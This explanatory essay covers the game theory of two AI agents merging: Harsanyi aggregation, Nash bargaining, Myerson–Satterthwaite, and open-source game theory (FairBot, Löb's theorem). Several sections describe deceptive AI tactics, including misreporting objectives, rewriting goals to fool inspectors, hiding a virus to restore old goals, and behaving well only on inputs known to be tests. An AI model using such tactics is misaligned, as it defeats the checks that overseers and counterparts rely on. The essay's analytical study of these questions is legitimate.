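# The cost of verifying another AI agent's objectives before merging with it

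## What would it mean for two AI agents to merge, and what must each know first?

Merging is a proposed way for two AI agents with different goals to end their rivalry. Both transfer their resources to one successor, which pursues an agreed combination of their objectives. Writers on AI and game theory have discussed the idea since at least 2008, mostly as a reason to expect that advanced AI systems will cooperate more easily than people or states do. But before an agent gives up everything it controls, it needs good reason to believe what the other agent has told it about its goals. Checking those claims takes resources, and may take a lot of them when the agents resemble current AI systems.

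### Agents and their objectives

An agent takes in observations and chooses actions by a rule called its policy. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies this broad definition to robots, corporations and web-based AI systems. An agent's objective is what its choices aim at across situations. Saying that an AI agent "wants" something is shorthand for describing its objective and makes no claim about feelings.

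Theorists model the objective as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, when an argument needs arithmetic. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, build the numbers from choices between gambles. The agent's worst outcome gets the number 0 and its best gets 1. An outcome in between has utility p if the agent would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Such an agent ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The endpoints 0 and 1 are a convention, since multiplying all the numbers by ten or adding five to each leaves the agent's choices the same.

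In a simple program, a reader can find the objective in the source code. A chess program, for example, may have a line in its scoring function that values a queen at nine points and a pawn at one. Most modern AI systems are neural networks and have no such line. Their behaviour comes from learned weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts until the network's outputs score well. Any objective the network has learned is spread across those weights, mixed in with its knowledge and skills, and may differ from the score that training rewarded. It may not even be a utility function. Clifton (2020), in the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that some trained systems may act on a tangle of decision-making heuristics that a utility function would not easily capture.

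### Trading or merging

Much of the later discussion builds on a comparison that Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, posted to a mailing list in July 2008. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) starts with two corporations that could gain by cooperating. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has information the other lacks. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise because managers and employees do not automatically act in the owners' interest.

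Dai argued that for AIs, the balance favours merging. Two AIs can create a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then hand it all their information and physical assets. If they traded instead, they would incur overheads on every deal. The new AI would have no lasting agency costs, because its builders give it the agreed objective from the start. The original AIs need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will optimise the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. If he was right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent.

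Dai also considered a version without a new AI, in which the members of a group rewrite themselves to share one utility function. This works only if somebody, perhaps a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the rewriting. He noticed that the process may stall when only two merged groups remain, because no third party is left to do this.

Important consequences for humans depend on whether the check is as easy as Dai supposed. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on the same laws to protect them. He also thought that an AI that lets a human shut it down or alter it would be unable to merge with one that does not, which would put the controllable AI at a competitive disadvantage.

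One disadvantage of merging, compared with trading, is that a merged agent has nothing left to withhold if its partner turns out to cheat. If a trader's partner cheats on the first delivery, the trader can stop trading and lose only that delivery. An agent that merges must get from a single check all the assurance that a trader could build up over many small exchanges.

### The successor's objective

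Suppose that two delegates, AI agents that each act for one person or group, have claims on the same river valley. One acts for a farming cooperative and has utility function U1. The other acts for a conservation trust that wants the valley to become wetland again, and has utility function U2. If they merge, the successor maximises

s·U1 + (1 − s)·U2

where s is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficients s and 1 − s are the two delegates' shares in the successor's objective. The figures in the table are invented for illustration, with each delegate's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1.

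| Use of the valley | U1 (farming) | U2 (wetland) | Sum at s = 0.5 | Sum at s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All farmland | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Two thirds farmland | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.700 | **0.780** |
| One third farmland | 0.60 | 0.85 | **0.725** | 0.675 |
| All wetland | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.300 |

The 0.50 in the second row means that the trust's delegate would be indifferent between two thirds farmland for certain and an even chance of getting all or none of the valley. With equal shares, the successor farms one third of the land. At s = 0.7 it farms two thirds, and above about 0.83 it farms everything. The shares are meaningful only once both sides have fixed their scales, because multiplying U2 by ten would not change the trust's own choices but would make U2 far outweigh U1 in the sum.

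Suppose that both delegates and the successor rank prospects by expected utility. Suppose also that whenever one prospect is at least as good as another for both delegates, the successor ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better for either delegate. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the successor's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the delegates' utility functions, plus a constant.

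Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of this theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, as Mongin (1994) records in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. This dispute has little bearing on two merging agents, because they make no ethical claim. If the condition linking the successor's ranking to the delegates' rankings holds only approximately, the result is still close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that the two differ by at most half of the parameter that measures how far the condition has been relaxed.

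Differences in belief are a bigger obstacle to merging. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) describes cases in which rational AIs would turn down the merger he had proposed. In one, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units of utility to each. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which would otherwise bring 2 units. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its guess, which is more than 2, so it goes ahead. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying either one, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they don't merge.

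Critch and Russell illustrate their remedy with a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Before seeing it, both would rather bet on the colour than split the cake evenly. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 27, against 20 from splitting. A robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet, because the colour doesn't affect anyone's utility once the robot has seen the cake. With equal weights, it compares 15 for giving Alice everything, 20 for splitting and 15 for giving Bob everything, so it cuts the cake in half. To serve both parties as well as possible, the robot must shift the weights over time towards whichever of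 them better predicted its observations. If the cake is red, equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and Alice gets the whole cake.

In Dai's other case, the two AIs have the same beliefs. One gains 1 unit if at least 60 per cent of the universe within reach becomes paperclips, and nothing otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. A successor maximising the plain sum would pursue whichever goal was slightly likelier to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Each might accept a successor that gave it close to an even chance. Adjusting s until the two goals tie would not ensure this, because an indifferent successor has no reason to toss a coin, so the agreement has to prescribe the coin toss as well as the sum.

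Despite these cases, the weighted sum is still the basic form, and it is enough for agents with the same forecasts. But the cases do add to what the agents must know. Critch and Russell assume that each party knows the other's beliefs when the two create the successor, and call this assumption critical.

### Bargaining and enforcement

The two delegates still have to agree on a value of s. Political scientists separate this bargaining problem from the problem of enforcing a deal. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) describes a bargaining problem as one in which both sides would prefer any of several agreements to no agreement, but rank those agreements differently. The enforcement problem comes afterwards, when either side may gain in the short run by breaking the agreement.

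In the river valley, suppose that without a merger the delegates would spend years in court and each would end up with a utility of 0.3. This is their disagreement point, what each gets without a deal. Farming either one third or two thirds of the valley would give both more than 0.3. The cooperative's delegate will hold out for a value of s above about 0.54, where the successor switches from the smaller farm to the larger, and the trust's delegate will hold out for a value below that. Neither knows for certain how badly the other would do in court, so either could bluff.

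States enforce many of their agreements by threatening to retaliate. In Fearon's example, two states can leave each other's reconnaissance satellites alone because each expects to lose one of its own if it shoots one down. Such threats work only if the parties will still have the means to retaliate. Merging agents give up those means, so they must make their agreement binding before the handover by building its terms into the successor.

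Solving enforcement does not make the bargaining easier. In Fearon's model, when two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to keep in force, but each side also holds out longer for good terms because it will have to live with them. A merger is permanent, so if his reasoning carries over from states to AI agents, they should bargain very hard over s, and each will have strong reason to care whether the other's account of its situation is true.

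### Three facts to verify

An agent may need to establish that its counterpart wants what it claims to want, because the successor's choices depend on U2 as well as on s, and small errors can change them. If the trust's delegate really valued two thirds farmland at 0.6 rather than 0.5, an equal-shares successor that knew this would have farmed two thirds of the valley, and the cooperative's delegate would have had a utility of 0.9 instead of 0.6. Dai's check on the successor during construction would not catch the mistake, because the successor would be correctly optimising the function that both sides had written down. Agents could avoid the question by agreeing on particular outcomes, such as which fields to flood, instead of on utility functions, but they would then have an ordinary contract, with the overheads that merging was meant to remove.

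Each agent may also need to verify that the system it has inspected is the one that controls the resources. Clifton gives the example of two robots that read each other's programs and then each press a button to cooperate or defect. Unless each can verify that the program it read controls which button the other robot presses, that program may return "cooperate" while the robot defects. Similarly, an agent proposing a merger could open a harmless program to inspection while a different program holds the passwords to the bank accounts, which would make even a perfect reading of the first program's objective useless.

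Finally, each agent must know that the successor will do what the parties agreed. This is the one fact Dai has the agents check. Joint construction, in which both agents watch the successor being built before either hands anything over, is meant to make it easier to check. His argument is strongest when the builders write the objective as code. If the successor is a trained network, the parties can agree on s·U1 + (1 − s)·U2 and still be unsure whether training has produced a system that pursues it.

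### Reading a network and scanning a brain

In a question posted to the forum LessWrong, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, Jonathan Paulson (2023) wrote that future AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so talk of merging those functions is not much better founded than it would be for humans. To him, AIs reading each other's source code sounded like humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. An agent could instead copy its counterpart and run the copy through test scenarios, but it would need a sandbox, a sealed environment that the copy cannot escape or influence. Paulson expected AIs to find sandboxing hard for the same reasons humans do. He also was not persuaded that similar training would give AIs similar aims, since humans are even more alike and still struggle to coordinate.

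Dai replied that AIs which repeatedly improve themselves would probably end up with an explicit representation of their values, because it would protect them from drift and manipulation and make coordination easier. Even without one, he wrote, they could negotiate and jointly build successors whose values are a compromise. Another commenter proposed leaving the values inside the networks, having each network output a utility for a given situation, and adding the two outputs.

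That last proposal shows how objectives might be combined without anyone reading them. It doesn't guarantee that a network's owner acts on the number the network produces, which is what Paulson wanted to check. But his comparison somewhat understates how much an agent can disclose. A brain scan gives a coarse picture of activity, while an agent that hands over its learned weights provides every number exactly, in a form the recipient can run as often as it likes. The recipient still has no dependable way to get from those numbers to an objective.

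Verification cost includes the computing time, expert attention and delay that checking requires, as well as the information exposed by the agent being checked. The trust's delegate, for example, may have to show the cooperative's delegate the worst terms it would accept, along with learned weights that the cooperative's delegate could copy and study for weaknesses. If the merger then falls through, the trust's delegate cannot take back what it revealed.

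The error that remains after the check is separate from the verification cost. An agent about to hand over everything it owns might reasonably prefer a year of tests that miss one false report in a thousand to an afternoon's inspection that misses one in five.

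## What can an agent gain by misrepresenting its objectives?

When two agents settle the terms of a merger, each can gain by lying about its objective or about how well it would do alone. Economists have analysed such lies since the 1970s, mostly for people or firms dividing goods. Much of their work uses a bargaining formula that John Nash published in 1950.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Write u1 and u2 for the utilities that two agents would get from an agreement, and d1 and d2 for their utilities at the disagreement point. Among the agreements that both prefer to no deal, Nash's solution is the one that makes this product largest:

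(u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2)

Each bracket is one agent's gain over having no deal. Nash proved that, when the agents can also agree on lotteries, only this rule meets four conditions. It never picks an agreement if another would be better for one agent and no worse for the other. It gives equal utilities to agents in identical positions. Its choice stays the same if an agent multiplies all its utility numbers by ten or adds five to each. Its choice also stays the same if some of the agreements it didn't choose become unavailable.

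The condition about multiplying blocks the crudest lie. An agent gains nothing by claiming that every outcome matters to it ten times as much.

In the river valley, both delegates expect 0.3 from going to court. Farming one third of the valley gives them gains of 0.30 and 0.55, with a product of 0.165. Farming two thirds gives gains of 0.60 and 0.20, with a product of 0.12. If the delegates consider only the four uses in the table and no lotteries, Nash's solution is to farm one third. They can get this result by building a successor with any value of s between 0.2 and about 0.54.

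### Claiming to be less cautious

Suppose agents A and B must divide one unit of a resource, such as computing power, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. B's utility equals the amount it receives. A's utility is the square root of the amount it receives, so each additional increment is worth less to A than the one before. A is therefore risk-averse. It would accept as little as a guaranteed quarter of the unit in place of a 50% chance of getting all of it, while B would require a guaranteed half.

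If both tell the truth and A receives x, Nash's product is √x × (1 − x), which is largest when x is 1/3. A gets less than half because moving one hundredth of the unit from A to B, starting from an equal split, raises B's utility by 2 per cent and lowers A's by only about 1 per cent, so the product grows. Further transfers keep raising the product until the two percentages are equal, which happens when A has a third.

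If A claims that its utility is also linear, the product becomes x × (1 − x), and A gets half. The lie raises A's true utility from 0.58 to 0.71, and B receives 1/2 instead of 2/3.

More cautious players also do worse in other models of bargaining. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and greater toughness always raises the risk that the talks break down. Two identical players split the surplus equally, but if one is more risk-averse, that player gets less.

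B would struggle to catch A's lie by watching A's ordinary choices. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* points out that two people who both prefer more cake to less rank every slice in the same order. A bargaining rule that used only these rankings could give them different amounts only if they would fare differently without an agreement. Nash's solution also uses their attitudes to risk, so B would have to see A choose between gambles to learn whether A was lying.

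A could go further and claim to enjoy risk, for example by reporting a utility of x², but this would leave A worse off than telling the truth if the agents can use lotteries. Nash's solution would then be to toss a coin for the whole unit, which is worth only 0.5 to A by its true utility function.

B can lie too. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed the case in which both agents choose what utility function to report, but neither may claim to enjoy risk. When the agents are dividing a single resource, each does best by claiming to be indifferent to risk, whatever the other claims. Both therefore report linear utility and split the resource equally, regardless of their true attitudes to risk.

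With several resources, the agents may want different things, so a lie could in principle send resources to the wrong agent. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of commodities. His benchmark is a market in which both agents have equal incomes and prices adjust until total demand equals supply. Sobel proved that every outcome of a constrained version of this market, calculated from the agents' true utilities, is also an equilibrium of the game in which they lie, meaning that some false reports lead to that outcome and neither agent would gain by changing its own report. The result holds for Nash's bargaining solution and for a rival one associated with Raiffa, Kalai and Smorodinsky.

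Sobel's theorem is fairly reassuring because it implies that two lying agents can still reach the division an equal-income market would produce, which leaves no exchange that would benefit both. It does not guarantee this outcome, since the game may have other equilibria.

In these models, A's lie about risk has no further effect once A and B have divided a fixed stock. After a merger, however, the successor would keep applying the utility function that A reported. If A falsely reported linear utility, the successor would prefer, on A's behalf, an even chance of the whole unit to a guaranteed 0.45 of it. Under A's true utility function, the gamble is worth 0.50 and the guaranteed amount 0.67. An agent that expects its successor to face many risky decisions therefore has some reason to describe its objective honestly.

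### Exaggerating the value of no deal

A lie about the disagreement point does not have this drawback, because the successor never uses that number. Suppose A and B both have linear utility and would each get 0.2 without a deal. Nash's solution gives each of them 0.5. If A claims it would get 0.4 without a deal, the product to maximise is (x − 0.4) × (0.8 − x), and A gets 0.6. In general, A gains half of any overstatement, as long as a deal still looks possible.

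| A's claimed no-deal value | B's claimed no-deal value | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (true) | 0.20 (true) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 (true) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 (no deal) | 0.20 (no deal) |

Small, equal exaggerations cancel out, but large ones make the two claims add up to more than the whole resource, so no agreement seems able to satisfy both agents. They fail to reach a deal and get 0.2 each, although an honest bargain would have given each 0.5.

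The same lie works in the river valley. If the cooperative's delegate claims that it would get a utility of more than about 0.43 in court, when it would really get 0.3, Nash's solution switches from farming one third of the valley to farming two thirds. The delegate's utility rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and that of the trust's delegate falls from 0.85 to 0.5. To detect the lie, the trust's delegate would have to assess the strength of the cooperative's legal case. Reading the cooperative's objective would not help, because its delegate has reported U1 correctly.

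### Why a better bargaining rule is not enough

Nash's formula rewards these lies, so the agents might look for a rule that doesn't reward lying. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under certain conditions, any such rule has a drawback. In their model, a seller owns one indivisible item and a buyer may want it. Each knows what the item is worth to itself but not to the other. The two values are statistically independent, and each can fall anywhere within a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure beforehand that a trade would be worthwhile. Both parties care only about their expected gain in money.

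Under these conditions, no rule can achieve all of the following:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each party does best by reporting its value truthfully if the other does so.
- Neither party, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

The loss can be moderate. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best rule that meets the last three requirements allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades then fail, but these are the least valuable trades, so the parties lose only about 16 per cent of the total possible gain.

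An agent considering a merger is in some ways like the seller, since it gives up independent control for a share in the successor. But a merger need not match the theorem's model, so the theorem does not prove that such mergers must sometimes fail. If both agents are certain that some fixed terms would leave each better off than staying separate, they can adopt those terms without asking for any reports. The theorem also assumes that neither party can check the other's report. A reliable check would remove the private information that causes the problem.

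Fearon had used a similar idea in 1995 to explain why rational states go to war. War destroys resources, so there should usually be a settlement that both states prefer to fighting. According to Fearon, they may still fail to reach it because each has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent that information to get better terms. He also discussed wars that break out because a state cannot commit to keeping a settlement.

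Suppose that A and B can fight over the unit of resource. Each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. B thinks there is a three in four chance that A is weak, with a 40 per cent chance of winning, and a one in four chance that A is strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning. A weak A would settle for slightly more than 0.3, while a strong A would accept no less than 0.7. If B offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3 for certain. If it offers just over 0.3, it keeps almost 0.7 when A is weak and expects 0.1 from fighting when A is strong, for an average of about 0.55. B therefore makes the low offer, and they fight if A is strong, although giving A 0.8 and B 0.2 would have left both better off.

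A strong A cannot prevent the fight by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement. It could show B the evidence, but Fearon noted that states sometimes keep military advantages secret because an opponent who learned of them could prepare. An AI agent that proved its strength by revealing how it would attack could face the same problem.

Weak agents have their own reasons to avoid inspection. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that must defend a castle, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raids the surrounding fields if it is unsure. An AGI known to be incapable of lying would announce a strong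 castle, so its silence would reveal a weak one, and it would lose the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AGI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids the fields. The AGI is better off in the second case if a raid harms it less than half as much as losing the castle.

If agents can open themselves to inspection, refusing inspection has the same effect as the honest AGI's silence. An agent with a poor disagreement point may have to either reveal it or let the other side infer it from the refusal. Such an agent would prefer that no reliable check existed, even if it intended to honour a merger.

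### Making the lie true

Inspection could catch an agent that misstates its objectives, but some participants in forum discussions of merging have pointed out that the agent could escape detection by changing its objectives to match what it said. Suppose that A demands a larger part of the resource and falsely says that it would be furious with anything less. A then rewrites itself so that this becomes true, and invites B to watch the rebuilding or inspect the result. B finds that A's present objective is exactly as A described it, so A receives the larger part even if B's inspection is perfect.

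Miller and colleagues argue that a rational agent would change its utility function only if it expected the change to leave it better off by its old one. This usually requires that the agent care how others treat it and that others be able to observe its utility function at least partly. If the agent changed its behavior but kept its old objective, an observer who could read the objective would see no reason to treat it better.

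Better inspection could encourage agents to rewrite their own objectives, because a rewrite influences others only if they can observe it. When nobody can read an agent's objectives, the agent can only describe them, so it might as well lie. Lying no longer works once others can read the objectives, but the agent may still gain by changing them.

In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. One has altered itself so that getting less than 80 per cent would be enormously bad for it. The other agent will probably agree to give it $80. If both have made the same alteration, no split satisfies them both and they get nothing. Miller and colleagues think we should be very uncertain about how an AGI would change itself to gain an advantage, because negotiations vary so much.

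An agent might protect itself by becoming unwilling to reward such tactics. Miller and colleagues discuss this defence against blackmail, but find it hard to say what the agent should refuse. A demand for $80 looks like blackmail, but a demand for $50 looks reasonable. A café that withholds a coffee until the customer pays is not blackmailing anyone. An agent that refused too much would miss good deals.

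Another possible remedy is to base the shares on the objective each agent had before it began preparing to bargain. The agents could infer this from each other's earlier behavior or from training records. The records would have to be genuine, which hardware might attest to. A highly capable AI might also work out the other's original goals from its own historical knowledge and from simulations.

There are good reasons to doubt that equally capable agents could detect each other's misrepresented objectives. An agent that gets better at detecting deception also tends to get better at deceiving, so greater intelligence does not clearly favour the detector. Earlier behaviour is also hard to interpret. If an agent pursued one goal when it was less capable and appears to pursue another now, it may have sincerely changed, or it may have become better at hiding the original goal. And if agents could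 reliably discover each other's original goals from the past, they would have much less need to inspect each other now.

Miller and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about evidence from behaviour. An agent's actions reveal part of what it values, and it can disguise its values only by sometimes acting against them, which leaves it worse off. Self-modification makes old observations less informative, but other agents can partly predict the changes because the agent makes them to influence others.

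Basing the shares on past objectives works best when agents know about it long before they meet. An agent that expects this has no reason to rewrite itself. But an agent that has already made anything below 80 per cent unbearable will still turn down half, and its counterpart must then either give it at least 80 per cent or lose the deal.

### Losing part of the gain or losing everything

The lies described so far affect the terms of a merger that both agents intend to honour. The deceived agent usually loses only part of what it would have gained from an honest merger. When A claims a no-deal value of 0.4 instead of 0.2, B gets 0.4 instead of 0.5. If A claims 0.8, B gets 0.2, as much as it would have had alone. B will refuse anything worse, so it cannot lose more than the 0.3 that an honest merger would have added.

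An agent that does not intend to honour the merger can take much more. If B transfers all its resources to a successor that secretly works for A alone, B ends up with nothing, losing both the 0.2 it already had and the 0.3 it hoped to gain. B should therefore be willing to spend more resources on checking for this betrayal than on checking the terms.

An agent can deceive others about its intent without the deception showing in its current objective. Miller and colleagues point out that an AGI would best serve its old goals if it could convince others that it had changed them without actually doing so. It could approximate this by sincerely adopting the new utility function but hiding a computer virus near its own code, set to restore the old function later. The changed AGI would not want to revert, so an inspector who read its objective perfectly but missed the virus would wrongly conclude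 that it was trustworthy.

Such an AGI might not itself know about the virus. In a story that opens the paper, an AGI that once wanted only paperclips considers that its past self may have planted false memories to hide a way of switching back, so it uses a lot of computing power to search for one. Miller and colleagues conclude that the resources these precautions use and other agents' suspicion would make changing goals to win trust less worthwhile.

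The limit on what B can lose from a lie about terms also holds only if B can predict what the successor will do. Suppose the trust's delegate in the river valley supplies U2 as a neural network that nobody can read, and the two delegates agree on equal shares. The network's outputs match the table in every case the cooperative's delegate tests, but in an untested situation, such as a severe drought, the network assigns a value of 10 to turning the whole valley into wetland. The successor then floods all the farmland, as the agreed sum requires. The cooperative's delegate gets 0, when it could have had 0.3 by refusing to merge and going to court.

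## What does open-source game theory assume about inspecting another agent?

Open-source game theory studies games in which each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's source code before acting. It formalizes the idea, which Paulson doubted, that AIs could cooperate by reading each other's code. Much of this work concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, which resembles the last step of a merger. Both agents gain if they both hand over their resources, but each would gain more by keeping its own while the other hands over everything.

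### Cooperating with an exact copy

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below, with player A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
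| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gets 1 more by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that readable programs can change this result. He described a program that compares the other player's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called a stable pair of programs like this a program equilibrium.

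This program is brittle. If one player renames a variable or adds a blank line, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, although they would otherwise behave identically. The players must therefore agree on the exact text beforehand. Two agents made of learned weights could compare their files just as easily, but if their objectives are encoded in the weights, rivals with different objectives would find a mismatch.

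Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other's code. If both programs always defect, neither player can do better by changing only its own program.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more flexible program bases its choice on what the opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for the proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

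The original FairBot could search forever for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Because this version cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too, no opponent can exploit it as long as the formal system proves only true statements.

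Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This result is harder to see, because each program must prove that the other cooperates, but the other will cooperate only if it finds the same proof. When Critch and colleagues put this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

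The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write C for the statement "the two FairBots cooperate" and □C for "C has a proof". Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove

□C → C

then it can also prove C. FairBot's code makes the first statement easy to prove. If C has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so C is true.

Löb's own argument avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Call it Ψ, and let it state: "If this sentence has a proof, the FairBots cooperate." In symbols, Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → C. The argument has four steps:

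1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can then also prove that Ψ has a proof, and by combining this with Ψ itself it obtains a proof of C. Hence □Ψ → □C.
2. The FairBots cooperate if C has a proof, so □C → C.
3. Together, these give □Ψ → C. This is exactly what Ψ states, so the system has proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, and Ψ says that cooperation follows if it has one, the FairBots cooperate.

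When proof length is limited, the proof must also be short enough for the programs to find. Critch earlier proved a version of Löb's theorem that covers this case. Duclaux and colleagues rederived the result for a fully specified formal system and checked it with Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. They show that a large enough k exists but do not calculate it.

Critch and colleagues also studied a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. For large k, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though neither seems to have any evidence against the other. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem applies with defection in place of cooperation. Two copies of the suspicious program, by contrast, cooperate. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their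 inner workings should first consider moving from the trusting policy to the suspicious one.

They also conjectured that FairBot would exploit the trusting program if the two played each other. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for their formal system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces the trusting program, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates.

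### Simulating the opponent

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. The simplest such program runs the opponent's code with its own code as input and copies the result. If both players submit this program, neither finishes, because each simulation starts another one.

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed as a remedy a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. When two copies meet, each simulated copy may also cooperate outright, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Each program further up the chain then copies that cooperation. With ε at 5 per cent, the chain contains 19 nested simulations on average.

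This method protects an agent less than FairBot does, because Oesterheld's program still cooperates 5 per cent of the time against a player who always defects. With the payoffs above, the defector gets 0.15 on average, much less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, so it has no reason to defect. But an agent using this program to decide on a merger would have a 5 per cent chance of handing everything to a defector. It could reduce ε to 0.1 per cent, but the average chain would then grow to 999 simulations.

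### Applying the results to learned weights

All of these results assume that the code a player shows is the code that acts for it. This need not be true, as with Clifton's two robots. Agents made of learned weights are harder still to inspect, because their behaviour also depends on their instructions, stored memories and connected tools. An agent could truthfully disclose its weights but withhold an instruction to cheat. Proving that the disclosed files are the ones in use requires hardware.

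The results also assume that a reader can work out what the code will do, which can be difficult even for tiny programs. Critch and colleagues included an exercise, marked easy, about a short program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They wrote that it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent once the limit on its proof search is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues also examined all 78 pairings of twelve short programs and could determine the outcome of only 69. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof must be to show that another program's proof search will find nothing.

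Neural networks are much harder to reason about. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why one network cannot simply take another's learned weights as input. The receiving network would need an enormous input layer, and if each network had to read the other, both would have to keep growing. In addition, reordering a network's internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does, and two training runs can produce similar behaviour from very different weights.

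FairBot defects against an opponent whose cooperation it cannot verify within its search limit, even if that opponent would have cooperated. As Critch and colleagues point out, it rewards only legible cooperation. An agent that applied this rule to mergers would turn down a good partner whose learned weights were too opaque to verify, but that opacity would not expose it to betrayal.

Simulation looks more promising, because anyone with enough computing power can run a network without understanding it. In Oesterheld's game, the simulated program receives the same input as the real one, so its action is good evidence of what the real one will do. But a successor will face far more situations than anyone can simulate beforehand. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player can change how its program behaves on any input outside a known set of tests without being caught. Testing therefore deters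 cheating only if the program cannot tell a test from the real situation.

Open-source game theory also assumes that inspection takes no time or computation. The basic version of FairBot tries every string of characters in alphabetical order until it finds a proof, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the proof's length. In one example, Critch and colleagues set the search limit at a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages. But they note that two FairBots would finish in a fraction of a second if the correct proof were the first string they tried.

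This suggests that the agent under inspection could supply the proof, and its counterpart would only have to check it, without trusting the agent. Duclaux and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to write most of their roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, and relied on Lean to reject any mistakes. To do the same for a merger, an agent would need a precise statement of what its network will do and a proof that the statement is true. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to connect their toy programs with large neural networks.

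The basic theory also leaves out computing time and the information an agent reveals by disclosing its code. Some later models do reduce a player's payoff when it simulates its opponent.

### Knowing the action without knowing the objective

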